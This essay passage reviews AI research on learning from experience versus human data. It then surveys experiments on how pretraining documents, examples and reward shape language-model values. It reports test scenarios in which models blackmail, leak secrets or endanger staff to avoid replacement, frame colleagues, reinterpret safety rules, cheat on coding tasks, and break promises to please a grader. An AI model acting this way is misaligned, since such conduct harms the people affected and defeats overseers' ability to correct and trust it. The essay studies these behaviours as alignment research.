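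That comparison favours Sutton, but it doesn't fully settle the engineers' question. The network trained on human games learned by imitation alone, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have done if it had gone on to learn from reward. Patel thinks that human games did AlphaGo no great harm, since it was still better than any person, and that they stop being useful once a program has played enough. Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. The programmers can supply the rules exactly, and one side wins every game, so even two random players produce a reward, whereas someone who hunts seals at random catches nothing.

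DeepMind has also shown that a program can learn to imitate because imitation helps it succeed at a task. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained agents in simulated landscapes to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agents didn't know the order, but an expert who did was often nearby. The researchers used no human data in training and gave no reward for following the expert. The agents learned to follow it anyway, and could repeat the route after the expert had gone, including when the expert was a person. This fits Sutton's view that trial and error is the more basic process, and Heyes's view that experience builds the ability to imitate, though the agents still got the order from an expert.

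### Two companies that bet on experience

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Silver considers language models limited because they rely on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, one of the company's investors describes the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent will learn from its own actions in "a world built to teach it". If people build that world, they will also decide much of what there is to learn in it.

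Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want an agent that keeps learning while it works and uses about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. They reason that the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what her particular clients want, which is not on the internet. Today's networks are bad at this kind of learning because new training often overwrites what they learned earlier. Sutton proposes giving every adjustable number in the network its own learning speed, so that most barely change. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, adds that the agent should keep creating its own abstractions.

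Oak Lab's founders object less to human data than Ineffable's investor does. Javed told Sequoia Capital that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and that an agent's experience should include human culture. Sutton called learning from others "extremely important". Their view is close to Patel's, although Javed thinks existing models can't simply switch to the new methods and somebody would have to train a new one from scratch.

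Sutton also expects machines to have a substitute for culture. Every child has to learn about the world anew, but an engineer can copy a trained machine and let the copy continue learning. He told Patel that this would matter much more than learning from people. He also saw a danger in sharing knowledge this directly, because a machine that absorbs another's knowledge could come under the other's control. People face a milder risk from bad advice, which they take in one sentence at a time.

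### Proofs by machines that began with human text

The strongest public models of late 2026 are still trained first on human text and then with reward. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *AI #196* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. Each solution took an average of three hours of computing, according to *AI #189*, also by Mowshowitz.

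These results count heavily against one of Sutton's claims. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI can imitate but cannot make real discoveries, because it can't evaluate its own output (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real discovery by any ordinary standard. Sutton could reply that Lean did the evaluating, but he has always wanted machines to test their ideas against something other than human opinion, and a proof checker lets them do that. A model that started with human text was still able to learn this way.

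He gave a better defence before any of these proofs appeared, telling Patel in 2025 that mathematics is more like ordinary planning because its rules are known, whereas people have to learn how the physical world works. He later told Sequoia Capital that no AI system had both learned a model of its world and planned with it. This was too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero had done both in Atari games. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself. The proofs don't settle that narrower claim, because a model trained on the mathematical literature starts with thousands of abstractions that people discovered.

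The proofs also show little about learning physical skills. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out how to navigate this way before they could write the training data, but a drone that learned from its own flights might not need them to work it out.

The proofs also do not show that human text was necessary. Patel says that nobody could have trained a model from scratch to do even the mathematics of 2025. The arithmetic of the 20-step proof makes this plausible, but the main evidence is that nobody has done it, and the two companies that might try only launched in 2026. If one of them builds a mathematician from experience alone, it will still have to decide what the machine should work on. A program with only axioms and a proof checker could prove theorems indefinitely without coming across the Riemann hypothesis, so somebody would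 probably have to tell it that this question was worth answering.

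## Values taught to language models by documents, examples and reward

Developers have to teach a language model what to aim for as well as how to reason, and they can do this with documents, examples or reward. To compare these methods, researchers can copy a half-trained model and teach each copy with a different one, keeping everything else the same. This allows a cleaner comparison than is possible with people, even identical twins. In these studies, a model's "value" means a steady tendency to favour some answers or actions over others, which need not involve anything like human wanting.

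### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Nearest equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | An enormous amount of text, mostly by people | Overhearing conversation |
| Midtraining | Chosen documents, for example about rules the model should follow | Testimony |
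| Fine-tuning | Questions with the wanted answers | Imitation |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Approval |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | A score for each attempt | Reward learning |

The equivalents are approximate. In each of the first three stages, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the next token of the text more probable. A document that explains a rule and an example that follows it therefore differ in content and layout, but the model learns from both by the same process. In the last two stages, a grader, which is often another program, judges which answers are better.

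### Opinions picked up from example answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when a model's opinions form. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points after pretraining, using 550 questions on 11 subjects (for example, whether a country should stop immigration). Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The models' opinions shifted early in fine-tuning, towards those in the examples. WildChat is a set of real conversations with an older chatbot, and 72 per cent of the relevant ones were neutral. After training on it, the smallest model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and the rate neared its peak within the first tenth of the training. In another set, Alpaca, 67 per cent of the relevant examples were supportive, and training on it made the same model's answers supportive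 of immigration 15 points more often. Both sets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in opinions was unintended.

Preference training then changed much less. One common method, direct preference optimisation, compares how probable an answer is now with how probable it was before this stage:

r = log(probability now / probability before)

chance of ranking the pair correctly = σ(β × (r for the better answer − r for the worse one))

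Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. Both values of r start at 0, so the chance starts at 50 per cent. With β set to 1, the chance rises to 94 per cent if the better answer becomes four times as probable and the worse one a quarter as probable. If both answers support immigration and one is just clearer, the model can improve its score by learning to write clearly. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in two popular datasets differed in style but hardly in opinion.

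They then made their own set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of something and one against. Training the smallest model to prefer the favourable answers through direct preference optimisation raised its support for immigration by 53 points. A second method, PPO, left its support unchanged, because PPO penalises a model for moving away from what it learned in fine-tuning. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. The finding that reward barely moves values therefore results partly from how engineers set up the training. A third method was an exception to this finding, raising support for action on climate change by 27 points even with ordinary preference data.

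A team at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern in commercial models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned them, and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both scored about the same on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at programming. The team does not claim that the result holds for other companies' models.

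Even so, reward may have helped shape these values, because the example answers often come from another model. In a later post, the Google DeepMind team describes how Gemini 3 Flash learned odd habits from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, such as doubting that the year was 2026. If a teacher model learned a habit from reward, a student model can then pick it up by imitation.

Filtering the examples did not stop the student from picking up the habit. About 7 per cent of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. The habit largely disappeared when the team replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's, but it stayed when they deleted the prompts. The student must have picked it up from answers that didn't mention a date, whereas a child who copies a needless step has seen somebody do it. The researchers don't know what in those answers caused it.

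### Stories about how an AI behaves

Pretraining text contains a good deal about artificial intelligence, including fiction in which machines lie and seize power. A model might learn from it to expect AIs to behave in certain ways, much as children pick up a life script, and then act accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing only the text about AI in each version's training data. They gave each version thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to the AI. In one situation, the AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

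| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, questions with matching stories | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual mixture plus stories of badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| The usual mixture plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1 per cent of the text. The first column overstates how well the method works, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents around each of those questions. The second column doesn't have this problem, and harmful choices fell there by at least as large a proportion.

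Adding stories of AI behaving well helped more than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the stories show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model that has read almost nothing about AI has no such examples to draw on. The effect lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest after this training, the model given the stories made harmful choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model given the usual mixture. Adding the stories only at the very end of the initial training worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

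Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, however. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same stories on a model similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 good stories, another on 230,000 bad ones, and a third on none. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

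On questions like those above, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad stories had similar effects, and both copies behaved at least as well as the one given no stories. When the copies carried out tasks by themselves, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the stories may work by making misbehaviour a more prominent subject, whichever way they end. If so, they act more as a reminder of the subject than as evidence of how AIs behave. The company used only one kind of story, so other documents might work better.

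### One set of cheese preferences and two explanations

Documents can also explain examples that a model has yet to see. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

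The first copy later favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had less effect without the cheese conversations. This comparison is close to the ideal test of where a person got a value, because the two learners had the same examples to imitate and had only heard different things about them. The result also fits the theory that what a child learns from praise for sharing depends on what she thinks she is being praised for. But both copies already had the concepts of affordability and America from pretraining, so the documents only had to connect them with cheese.

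Li and colleagues also tested the method in a higher-stakes scenario, in which a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained, among other things, why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

| Teaching | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
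|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The examples were ordinary conversations, so the models had to apply what they had learned to a very different situation. Given enough examples with reasoning, however, the newer model did about as well without the documents. For that model, the documents may only reduce the number of examples needed.

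Explaining a rule seems to help a model apply it as its author intended. Li and colleagues compared documents that only stated five rules with documents that also explained them. With the rules alone, the older model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harmful actions at a rate of 20 per cent. More detailed sub-rules cut the rate to 12 per cent, and explanations of similar length cut it to 2 per cent.

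### Showing Claude what to do and explaining why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared the effects of demonstrations and explanations on the company's Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague, and it did something of this kind in 22 per cent of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, although the assistant refused just as consistently in both sets of examples.

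In a more surprising set of examples, the AI faced no temptations. Users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant answered thoughtfully. These examples worked at least as well as the best refusals, with about a tenth as much text. A person might similarly become more honest by advising a friend, though the researchers did not test people.

We can't be sure that the reasons made the difference. In preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the answers in many ways besides adding reasons.

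Kutasov and colleagues also used documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In one comparison, these cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. It therefore did not test whether the documents' effect would survive training that conflicted with them.

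### When examples contradict the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested such a conflict in an invented world where AI clerks choose crews for trading voyages. Clerks who follow the Charter choose by qualifications and whose turn it is, ignoring price, while those with the rival motive, Coin, choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about the Charter, repeated four times for a total of 190 million tokens. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive.

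When the researchers later gave the model cases where the two motives led to different choices, it followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time. A copy that had read about Coin chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. So far, this matches the cheese result.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew instead of the Charter's choice. The model now followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time. An equal change in the opposite direction reduced how often the Coin copy chose the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent.

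The two per cent of examples that contradict the Charter can outweigh the documents, because the other 98 per cent are no evidence for either motive. Say the documents make a learner 99 per cent sure that clerks follow the Charter. If a clerk who follows it would wrongly take the cheapest crew one time in ten, and a Coin clerk always would, each contrary example makes the Charter ten times less likely relative to Coin. Two examples bring the odds to about even, and 164 make Coin all but certain. A network doesn't calculate this way, but one that shifts towards Coin after seeing these examples hasn't obviously failed. A child who has heard a lot about honesty and then sees her father lie whenever the truth would cost him money will also conclude that he puts money first.

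This defence doesn't cover the case where the researchers used equal numbers of examples for each motive. Both the Charter and the Coin copies still moved away from what they had read. Balanced evidence should leave a belief unchanged, unless the model learns from it that clerks act partly on each motive.

Documents also helped only partly with rules that the examples left out. In another test, the examples illustrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. For the other two, reading about the Charter raised the largest model's success from 19 to 53 per cent, and that of a model with 27 billion parameters from 26 to 37 per cent. The benefit shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of those two clauses from the documents. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from examples in the documents rather than from explanation.

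Reinforcement learning weakened the taught motive further. The researchers trained a 26-billion-parameter model on cases where following the Charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same choice. They either showed the model the right choices or rewarded it for finding them. After the demonstrations, a copy that had earlier been trained on documents about the Charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a copy that had not. After the rewards, the difference was 8 points, and both copies usually chose the cheapest crew. Choosing by price was simpler than applying the Charter's seven clauses and earned the same reward.

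The Anthropic and Baines results are compatible, because Anthropic's later training supported its documents. But training on unrelated material may be enough to weaken a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. A copy trained on documents scored 77 per cent on their test, against 40 per cent for one trained on questions and answers. After training on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals, both scored about 52 per cent. The original gap is hard to interpret, because the copy trained on documents had received 27 times as many tokens about compassion.

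### Professing a value without acting on it

The two versions of the Charter model chose crews very differently but were hard to tell apart in conversation. The answers of the version that had seen the 164 contrary examples still showed knowledge of the Charter's clauses and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. In the reward experiment, when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then took the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had lost some of the rules or retained them without applying them.

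Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, looked for this gap in a different way. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model then defended the idea, even in debate. If it had really adopted the idea, learning to cheat should not have made it behave worse elsewhere. Yet after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it behaved worse in unrelated situations than a model that had not been trained on the documents.

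The documents did work when Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating with particular ethical opinions previously unrelated to it. They think giving a model a new association is easier than overriding an old one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also abandoned the invented Charter, which had much less to override.

Kutasov and colleagues found another form of the gap in a model trained on documents about the constitution. The model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. It had learned facts about a character called Claude without fully treating them as facts about itself. A pupil can likewise learn what a good citizen does without applying it to her own life.

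People often profess values that they don't act on. Their behavior can also change without a change in how they describe themselves. The Turkish pupils who had taken lessons in patience made more patient choices years later but did not rate their own self-control any higher. In people as well as models, then, asking about a value is a poor substitute for seeing what the learner does when acting on it means giving something up.

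### Learning to please the grader

Reward can also lead a model to attend to the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because an honest model and a purely reward-seeking one will behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

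The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them on opposite sets of documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The models came from an early and a late point in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 and had no safety training.

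| Point in training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Reading that honesty would earn the reward did change its behaviour.

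*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes applying the same method to harmless choices of programming style. As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between two authorities that were not graders changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original model.

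This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that reward changes values very little, because Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions, and the tests of Gemini did not set a grader's wishes against a developer's. A model could score the same on all of those tests before and after reinforcement learning even if its reason for behaving well had changed. The o3 results also come from a run without safety training, so we can't infer from them how the released model behaves.

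Højmark and colleagues' definition leaves open whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its parameters. The same question arose about the children who worked for plastic discs. However, the experiment does separate the effects of documents and reward, because the models learned from documents what the grader would reward, while their tendency to act on that knowledge grew with reward.

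### How far the parallel with people holds

A person who reads a document can decide that its author is dishonest. Training adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever the document contains, and the model has much less chance to reject it. Højmark and colleagues relied on this difference. Some of their claims were absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on one way of writing loops, and they expected a model to disbelieve these if it met them in a conversation. A claim made in conversation is therefore closer to human testimony than one in a training document. Baines and colleagues also mention research in which models failed to learn the negations in their documents. People rarely make this mistake when they hear, for example, that a berry is not edible.

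The amount of teaching also differs greatly. The children who followed the green group's example had heard a few sentences about it. The Charter documents, which are all about how to assign crews to ships, would take nearly 4,000 hours to read aloud, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 150 words a minute. The model went through them four times, which for a person would mean listening for eight hours a day for more than five years.

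Models also get much less feedback that could count against what they are taught. A woman who learned from others to want to be a lawyer may find that the work gives her headaches, and her friends may tell her to quit. A model has no body that gets tired and no friends growing up alongside it. Its developers choose its rewards, and nothing in its training corresponds to discovering that a goal makes its own life worse.

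A language model has no childhood, so its developers decide the order of its training, and later training can easily undo what it learned earlier. People's ethical values seem more stable once they have grown up, so it would be risky to conclude from the Charter experiment that a few bad examples would undo a careful upbringing.

The experiments also involve fewer separately trained models than their sample sizes suggest. Baines and colleagues trained most of their versions only once, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat theirs. Asking one model thousands of questions, like asking one child, shows accurately what that learner does, but not how much another learner given the same lessons would differ. Li and colleagues repeated their main comparisons four times, so their results are more reliable.

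The evidence for the claim about borrowed concepts is limited mainly because nearly all of these models began with a huge stock of human ideas. The experiments can show what makes a model act on an idea it already has, but they rarely show where an idea comes from. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI by filtering out about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. To study where an idea comes from, researchers could use a similar filter to remove every mention of pensions, retirement and saving for old age. They could then take a model trained on the remaining text, train it by reward on thousands of simulated working lives, and see whether it ever began to save money and could explain what the money was for.
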